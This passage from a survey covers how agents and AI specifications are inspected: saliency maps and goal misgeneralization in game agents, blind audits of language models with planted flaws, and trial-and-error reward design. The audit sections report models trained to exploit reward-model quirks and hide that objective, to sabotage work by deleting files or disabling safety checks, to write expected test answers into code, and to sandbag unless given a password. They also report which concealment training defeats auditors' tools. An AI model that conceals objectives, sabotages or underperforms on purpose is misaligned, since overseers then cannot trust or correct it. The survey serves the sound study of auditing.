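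They checked some of these findings by editing the network. When they stopped the next layer from receiving the buzzsaw feature, the agent died at a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, and its other abilities did not measurably change. This is much stronger evidence than a picture, because they could predict the edit's effect from the feature. But when they made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent died at them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

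Hilton and colleagues did not report blinding the agent to coins. If they had blinded it and it had still completed as many levels as before, they would have had reason to doubt that it was looking for the coin.

They warned that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total on every training level.

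Hilton and colleagues also found that features were easier to interpret in networks trained on more levels. Two researchers rated the features of two networks for each number of levels. They judged between 4% and 53% of features interpretable in the networks trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely about the same network. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network forms clear features for whatever varies in training. If that is right, tools of this kind will work worst on things that never vary, such as the position of the coin, and these are also the things that allow an agent to learn the wrong goal.

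### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting coins alone could have hidden this and suggested partial success, because an agent that heads right often runs into the coin anyway. In the replication reported in *CoinRun*, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

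When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 runs that reached it. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an inspector who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

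Their saliency maps of the critic left the coin's role unclear. The end wall was at least as bright as the coin, but the coin was sometimes bright too, so it might have mattered somewhat.

The team also ran the network that Hilton and colleagues had published. That agent too ignored the coin when it was moved, unless it happened to run into it. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the network faced other changes besides the coin's position, but the agent still reached the end. The earlier analysis had therefore found a coin feature in an agent that did not pursue coins. The analysis could still be right, because a critic can raise its estimate when a coin appears while the actor just heads right. But anyone who inferred from the coin feature that the agent's goal was to get the coin would have been mistaken.

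An inspector who suspects that two goals coincided in training may still be unable to predict which one the agent learned. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, they went for the gem 89% of the time. Nobody could have predicted from the training reward that colour would matter more than shape.

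### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The built-in opponent in Pong follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents can learn to use the opponent's paddle to position their own. The ordinary agents in the study scored highly, and saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their actions. When the researchers hid the opponent from view but let it keep playing, these agents failed even to catch the ball.

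The researchers found this flaw with the help of agents designed for people to read. These agents choose an action in three steps:

1. A detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree picks an action based on these relations. The researchers first train a small network for this step and then convert it into a tree.

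A person can follow the tree and see whether a choice depends on the distance between the two paddles. They can also remove that relation, so the agent has to rely on something else, such as the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues report that this corrected the fault.

Reading the tree is reliable because the tree is the policy itself rather than a separate explanation of it. But it describes only that agent, so the researchers still had to hide the opponent to show that ordinary agents had the same fault. On nine Atari games, the readable agents scored about as well as ordinary ones or better, but most of the experiments gave them ready-made lists of objects. The cleaning robot would instead have to recognise rubbish in its camera images, and someone would have to work out which relations between objects matter in a kitchen.

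### Maps of a learned reward

When the specification is a reward model, an inspector can also make saliency maps of the reward itself before any agent trains on it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used such maps to look for failures and predict how robust the rewards would be. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental aspects of the environment in surprising ways, and that the maps often responded to irrelevant changes in the reward.

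Suppose a learned reward gives the cleaning robot 1 point for rubbish in the bin and 3 points for sunlight in the room. Applying the formula above to the reward gives a saliency of 4.5 for hiding the sunlight and 0.5 for hiding the rubbish, so the window dominates the map. The map looks the same whether or not the robot can affect the sunlight. If it can't, every policy gets the same bonus and the bonus is harmless, but if it can open the curtains, it may learn to do that instead of cleaning.

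Jenner and Gleave (2022) address this problem in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* by converting a learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one before displaying it. For a robot that can't reach the curtains, this could mean removing the bonus for sunlight. They report that the simplified rewards were often significantly easier to understand.

### Checking the maps against a known answer

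People usually don't know what the network relies on, so they can't easily tell whether a map is right. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a way to build the answer into a set of labelled images. The experimenter changes the labels so that the original features, such as the medical signs in a scan, predict them less well, then adds a new feature that does predict them, such as a watermark. In the extreme case, coin flips decide the labels and every positive image carries the watermark. A network that ignores the watermark would then be right about half the time on average on new images, so one that is right 98% of the time must be using it. A good map should highlight the watermark, and a program can check whether it does.

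*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) found that some widely used attribution methods were more likely than others to exaggerate a feature's importance. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods in a fully synthetic setting, notes that different methods sometimes give inconsistent results for the same input.

Tests of saliency maps on classifiers may not carry over to agents. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods for making these maps on agents for four games. They checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned, and whether degrading the highlighted areas affected its output. Which method to choose depended on the situation. They point out that the outputs of many agents combine how good the current situation is with how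 good each action is. Blurring an enemy could therefore raise the value of every action without changing which one is best, just as adding 2 to every logit doesn't change a classifier's top prediction.

Later research has mostly added to the criticism. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that explanations designed to match an agent's actions may highlight irrelevant or misplaced features. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, says that tools for interpreting vision networks often fail on agents trained by reinforcement learning. It adds that one behaviour is hard to isolate because researchers must recreate the environment and the actions that led to it. In 2025, researchers were still trying to make agents' attention maps match the objects on the screen.

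### Finding a flaw or illustrating one

Greydanus and colleagues had added the hint pixels themselves, so they knew where to look on the map, and they had a sound agent for comparison. An inspector with a single unfamiliar agent has neither advantage, and may see several bright patches without knowing which, if any, indicate a flaw.

A demonstration on a known flaw also gives little evidence about false alarms. Suppose inspectors using a tool flag 80% of faulty agents and 20% of sound ones, and 50 agents out of 1,000 are faulty. They will flag 40 faulty agents and 190 sound ones, so only about 17% of the agents they flag are faulty. None of the experiments on game-playing agents measured both rates.

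The Pong discovery is more convincing because it led to a prediction that could have failed. If the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, hiding it should have ruined their play, and it did.

Greydanus and colleagues came close to a discovery of this kind with Ms. Pac-Man. Their agents played badly, and the maps showed that the agents tracked neither the ghosts nor their own character. This led the researchers to examine the reward function, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost earned zero reward rather than a penalty. They suspected that this was why the agents did not learn to avoid ghosts. They could have tested the idea by adding a penalty and retraining the agents, but they left the use of such insights to future work.

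## Blind audits of language models with a planted flaw

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a language model, either the model is sound or the audit missed something. In a blind audit, auditors look for a flaw that other people planted in the model, and those people can check the auditors' answer. The auditors do not know what to look for, whereas Greydanus and colleagues knew about their hint pixels. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for experiments. Some blind audits also include sound models to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

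### A model trained to exploit its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known blind audit in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They built a language model that concealed its objective, which was to exploit the quirks of reward models instead of being helpful.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model:

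1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for needless decimal places and for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. They sampled several answers to each of many ordinary questions and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited more of these biases. They left out five biases at this stage.
3. They had another language model invent conversations designed to extract a confession, and trained the target to prefer replies that gave nothing away.

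Marks and colleagues had used a different training method in the second stage, with example answers followed by reinforcement learning.

The five biases left out of the second stage help show whether the model learned an objective or only a set of habits. A model with only habits would have no reason to exploit a bias it had only read about. The replicated model exploited these five biases more after the second stage, so it behaved as if its objective were to do whatever it had read that reward models like. Concealment also served this objective, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models heavily penalise any answer in which the model admits that training might have distorted its behaviour.

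### How auditors could find the objective

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its hidden objective. Asking the model directly was of little use after the concealment training, but Marks and colleagues found two other methods that work from the model's outputs alone. In persona sampling, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. In the other method, the auditor gives the model an unfinished text about "the assistant" to continue, which revealed such information in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, an auditor has a better than even chance of getting at least one revealing sample in six attempts. Both methods require control over the model's raw input text, which an ordinary chat window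 does not give. In the replication, concealment training reduced the success of both methods to nearly zero, so an auditor limited to them would probably have failed.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, so the auditor can read the active ones as a rough list of what the model is processing.

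*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams in the original audit identifying the objective by inspecting such features. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that became active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also responded to the invented documents about biases, which is good evidence that the model had connected these odd behaviours to the documents. However, the researchers knew the answer when they searched, and in the original Llama the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. They are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team.

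An auditor with the training data can also search it. The invented documents explain the whole scheme, so an auditor who wonders why the model keeps putting chocolate in recipes might find the reason by searching for "chocolate". Real training data may contain the cause of a flaw but no explanation of it.

### Automated auditors

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, introduced language-model auditors, which can start afresh each time. One, an investigator, could chat with the hidden-objective model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and often stuck to an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many investigators run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%.

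Extra attempts alone could explain this increase. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.13 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$$

A larger pool would be even more likely to include someone who had found the answer. If the pool had more than four investigators, either they tended to make the same mistakes or some correct findings were left out of the final answer.

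Three of the four human teams succeeded, a higher rate than the investigator's 42%, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Anthropic also used this game while developing the investigator, so the 42% may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to the investigator's successes.

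A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many transcripts it marked as possibly worrying.

### Comparing tools on many models

A tool may succeed on a single model by luck, so *AuditBench* provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another gets past impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models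 to conceal the behaviour, using a weaker and a stronger form of training. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, before concealment training, models confessed to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned it from conversations and 51% if they had learned it from documents. After the stronger form, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent made sixteen attempts per model with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

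| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Persona sampling, text completion or prefilling, with prompts from the auditor | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
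| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first few words of the model's reply so that the model has to continue from there. The percentages are a poor measure of false alarms, since all 56 models had a planted flaw and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

Tools that read or change the model's internal activity gave mixed results. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they made the auditor slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models, but they did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight with the autoencoder,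 whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments. With text completion and prompts from the helper model, it succeeded in 15.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals add anything to asking the model for its reasons. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to give the true reason for a decision, some a false reason based on other facts, and some no reason. An automated auditor saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

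When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the models' internals. When the reasons were false or missing, only tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the output reliably helped, improving accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Saliency maps do much the same for parts of a picture. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

These results seem to conflict with the success of sparse autoencoders in the hidden-objective audit. One possible reason is that the autoencoder in that audit was trained on the invented documents, so it could form features for the biases they described. *AuditBench* and *Pando* used general-purpose autoencoders made for the original models. No study here compares the two kinds on the same flaw. If the difference matters, an auditor using a sparse autoencoder may first have to guess what to train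 it on.

### When the right clue does not lead to the right answer

The same tool can do much better when the auditor doesn't have to decide how to use it. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered plain text completion, the *AuditBench* auditor never used it. Prefilling was less effective because the auditor often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have said anyway. The helper model supplied many different prompts, so the auditor didn't have to come up with them.

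Tools could also distract the auditor. When given Petri's reports, it asked the model about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of the attempts it used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri. One planted behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals. The auditor found this in 60 of 64 attempts by chatting with the model, but in only 37 with Petri. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the auditor then spent its time investigating these.

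In other cases, the auditor saw the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that wrote test answers into its code, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never asked for a program that would have to pass impossible tests. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor called it sycophancy.

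Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It means that how well a tool surfaces clues is a poor measure of how much it helps an auditor. Human experts might recognise more of these clues than Haiku did, but that would have to be tested separately.

### A person and an automated auditor together

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an automated auditor. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files or disabling safety checks, and included two versions without this training. They did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations and summarised them. A researcher who does this job before Anthropic's real releases then had two hours to study the material and judge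 each model.

He classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do once in 32 attempts on average. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. The automated auditor's overall scores and summaries revealed only one of the saboteurs.

For the other two, the automated auditor had almost always flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its overall report left them out. Their average scores didn't stand out either. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

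This is the clearest evidence so far that a person adds something to an automated audit, but it comes from one expert and five models. No auditor worked without the automated tool, so the experiment can't show how much the tool helped the expert. The audit was hard partly because the two models without sabotage training misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. With better-behaved models for comparison, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

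### An audit against a team that wants to win

Auditors did much worse when the people who planted the flaws were trying to defeat the audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to find models that hid their abilities in tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. Two of five models sandbagged unless their input contained a secret password. One of these, Cedar, had trained on the outputs of a smaller model, so its errors looked like a weak model's genuine errors.

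The other three models were decoys. One overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a large model performing badly.

After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They put the probability that each decoy was sandbagging above 90% and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They had tried deception probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The probes gave the right signal for Cedar but also raised false alarms on decoys, and the auditors did not rely on them.

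The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question raised Cedar's scores sharply, so they identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one decoy but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the second sandbagger, so they ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

The first result shows how easily a sound model can be designed to look flawed. It doesn't show that the auditors did worse than chance, since random guesses would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time. The training method has a similar weakness, because training on one answer sometimes improved the decoys too. A jump in scores may therefore reflect either a hidden ability or a newly learned one. This ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, since training on a correct example of the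 same task restored both sandbaggers to full performance.

### Different ways of planting the same flaw

In *AuditBench*, the auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. The best tool in the table owes its lead to the document models, on which it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts, depending on the concealment training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation models.

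Some of this variation could arise because one method plants a stronger flaw than another. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Seven passed. The main *AuditBench* results come from Llama models rather than Qwen models, and all of those Llama models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did. Still, an auditor is less at fault for missing a flaw that rarely appears than for missing one that appears constantly.

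Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks in small models, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method. Four interpretability tools still varied greatly in how well they revealed the same quirk. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk and the tool, so no method always made the quirk easiest to detect.

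### Are planted flaws easier or harder to find?

Many researchers suspect that planted flaws are unrealistically easy to find, because the flaw is usually the last thing the model learns. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after narrow finetuning. The differences revealed the purpose of the training even on seemingly unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared a model's outputs before and after the training that gave it the 52 reward-model biases. The words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the biases) and "AI", the theme that connects all the biases. A naturally acquired flaw would be one change among many, and an outside auditor may not have the earlier version of the model for comparison.

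In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues used one method that planted a quirk by mixing it into the data from a stage of the model's original training, instead of adding a separate stage at the end. This is closer to how a real flaw would arise, and it often made the quirk harder to detect. Quirks were usually much harder still to detect in a second model that had learned them by training on the first model's outputs. The models had about a billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the ones people use every day.

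Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, showed that the training used to plant a flaw often damages a model's other abilities. They re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. The flaw showed up more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the *Pando* models, they found that training on one-word answers could leave a model unable to give a reason when asked, so an auditor would have learned less from it than from an intact model.

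Planted flaws are also harder to find when they are deliberately hidden, and many natural flaws may not be. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that started sandbagging on its own might write out its reasoning about doing so, which an auditor could read, while a model trained directly to underperform can do so without such reasoning. But they note that a model that sandbags on its own might also adapt when someone tries to draw out its abilities, which would make it harder to catch than the models they trained.

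Success rates in blind audits depend on the flaw and on how it got into the model, so they don't carry over to natural flaws. Comparisons between tools on the same models are more useful, provided they hold across several ways of planting the flaw. A developer could test its own audits by mixing a flaw into the model's original training data, as Szablewski and colleagues did, but it would have to repeat part of the training for every flaw.

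## Whether inspection leads to better specifications

Fixing a fault that an inspector finds in a learned agent often means changing the reward. Designers usually write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then revise the reward and retrain until the behaviour looks right. Researchers call this trial-and-error reward design.

Almost everyone researchers have asked designs reward functions by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, corresponded with people who had trained self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They received explanations of how the rewards in eight papers had been designed, and all eight described trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward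 function.

Knox and colleagues accept the loop for two purposes. Watching an agent may teach designers something about what they want, as when the owner of a cleaning robot hears it at three in the morning and realises that quiet matters. Designers may also use the loop to tune reward shaping, which adds hints that speed up learning, provided they keep the hints separate from the reward that defines the task.

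Designers often mix the statement of a task with hints about how to do it. In 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, Knox and colleagues found hints in the reward, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. They examined eight of these 13 papers closely, and none described which parts of the reward stated the task and which were hints.

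### Thirty experts and a four-number reward

Booth and colleagues tested how well the loop works when experts use it on a tiny task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent lives on a grid with some walls, with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

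A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The reward 0, 0, 1, 1 states the aim directly by giving 1 whenever the agent is not hungry. Every learning algorithm available to the participants could learn from it, so anyone who wrote it and didn't change it would have had a correct reward.

The 30 participants, mostly PhD students, came from four American research universities and had all used, researched or studied reinforcement learning in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. Those whose submissions produced the ten best agents earned a bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% of them used shaping although they didn't need it.

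Food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and participants had to find a reward that worked for every placement. Afterwards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the plain task. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 people, or 53%, had submitted a reward that did not encode the task. (The non-experts who wrote rewards for Rani and colleagues also got 53% wrong, but the tasks are too different to compare.)

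Someone with a week instead of an hour might do better, and the first 12 participants worked on a larger grid, where only four of them succeeded. But real tasks need far more than four numbers, and their designers can't check their work by calculating the best policy.

### Why ranking the situations goes wrong

Most participants (83%) designed their reward by asking how good each situation was. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They thought it was better to be only hungry than only thirsty, so they gave 0.3 to the first and −0.35 to the second. An agent that maximises this reward stays at the water and drinks forever, even though the values seem sensible.

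The reason is that reinforcement learning adds rewards up over time. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the reward is −1 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.7 when it is only hungry, and 1 whenever it has just eaten. Food and water are six steps apart. If the agent stays at the water, thirst strikes after ten steps on average and takes one step to quench, so it earns about

$$\frac{10 \times 0.7 - 1}{11} \approx 0.55$$

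per step. If it goes to eat, it spends six steps walking to the food, about ten steps eating, and six steps walking back thirsty:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.7 + 10 \times 1 - 6 \times 1}{22} \approx 0.37$$

The second figure is too high, because it leaves out the step spent drinking and the chance that the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food. Including both lowers it to about 0.24. Either way, the best policy is never to eat, even though the designer gave eating the highest reward.

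A designer who watched this agent would notice the problem immediately. Suppose they lower the 0.7 to 0.5 and train again with the food three steps from the water. Staying at the water now earns 0.36 per step and going to eat earns about 0.44, so the agent eats and the designer is satisfied. But with the food six steps away, going to eat earns only about 0.18, so the agent would stay at the water again. At nine steps, the greatest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids, even lowering the reward for being only hungry to 0 wouldn't be enough. The penalties for being thirsty on the walk back would outweigh what the agent gains by eating.

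One participant submitted a reward that failed in this way. It gave the agent 0.5 for being only hungry, and it worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones. The participant told the experimenter that a positive reward for being only hungry was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. It is unclear whether they said this before or after settling on their reward. If it was before, they had identified the fault and still submitted a reward that contained it.

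Booth and colleagues identify this neglect of accumulation as the main cause of the invalid rewards. Only 30% of participants said anything that took accumulation into account. The diagnosis rests on a qualitative analysis of what people said, and Booth and colleagues don't report how often rewards were valid among people who ranked situations and people who didn't. However, 25 people ranked situations and 14 submitted valid rewards, so at least nine did both. Ranking situations is therefore risky but doesn't always fail.

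### Rewards that suit only one learner

The loop can also produce a reward that works well only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call such a reward overfit. It outperforms some alternative reward in the setting where the designer tuned it, but the alternative does better across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

To measure how much the setting matters, they let each of the four numbers take nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the reward functions again.

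They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means the two rankings agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs. Other changes of discount factor or learning rate gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. In a smaller comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 rewards the experts had written, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

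These figures probably overstate the problem a little. An average over ten agents is noisy, and noise pushes tau towards zero even if the true rankings agree. The discount factor also affects which policy is best, not only how the agent learns. But some of the differences are far too large to be noise. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further training runs with each discount factor, its agents were fed for an average of at least 86,000 of 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, and at most about 20,000 with 0.99.

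The experts' choices showed a similar pattern. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that clearly outperformed it on at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert tried a reward that kept agents trained with the DDQN algorithm fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps, but submitted one that kept them fed for about 1,000.

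This is a loose test of overfitting. A typical participant had discarded about three rewards, and with three algorithms, that gives about nine chances for a discarded reward to do better than the chosen one. The test also ignores which algorithm the participant was using, so some people may simply have chosen a reward that was worse for every learner. In either case, after several rounds of watching and revising, they had not chosen the most reliable reward they had tried.

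Good behaviour is therefore evidence about the reward and the learner together. Knox and colleagues add that designers probably train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched while tuning, so even the same algorithm may learn behaviour they haven't seen. Training a second agent with a different algorithm is a fairly easy way to find out whether the good behaviour is due to the reward or the learner.

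### Showing designers more environments

A third of the placements in Hungry Thirsty put food and water in opposite corners, the hardest kind of layout. Someone who trained four agents therefore had about a one in five chance of never seeing it. Two methods help designers deal with this variety.

In *Simplifying Reward Design Through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. Each reward only has to produce the right behaviour in its own environment, which is easier than finding four numbers that work everywhere. A program then looks for a single reward that would account for all of them. It treats the written rewards as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it, an approach known as inverse reward design. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because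 many of the experts' rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, search for environments in which the current reward would encourage the wrong behaviour, and show these to the designer. Posterior sampling also searches for revealing situations, but it needs the inspector to name a behaviour first, whereas He and Dragan's method starts from doubt about the reward. With the invented reward above, their search should soon produce an environment where the food is further from the water.

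Both methods depend on which environments are available. If nobody thought to include a kitchen with crumbs under the table, a designer can't write a reward for that case and a search can't find it. The designer also has to recognise the wrong behaviour when they see it.

### Comparing runs without training an agent

Designers can also check a reward without training an agent. They take two runs, decide which is better, and calculate which has the higher return. Knox and colleagues did this with nine published rewards for self-driving cars. In one run the car crashed halfway to its destination, and in the other it stayed parked. Seven of the rewards gave the crash the higher return.

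The remaining two needed a finer test. For any reward that ranks a successful trip above staying parked and staying parked above a crash, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. Then $p = 50/60$, or about 0.83, so driving has the higher expected return as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. On trips of 10 kilometres, that allows one crash every 55 kilometres. By this measure, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still do better by driving than by staying parked. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where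 real-world standards don't apply.)

Trial and error may encourage such lenient rewards. If the crash penalty is realistic, an agent that still drives badly will learn not to drive at all. A designer who sees that the car does not move may lower the penalty to get it going, and the next agent will look better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

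Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, and a program ranks the same runs by their returns under the proposed reward. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

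Here $P$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, $Q$ is the number ordered in opposite ways, $X_0$ is the number tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

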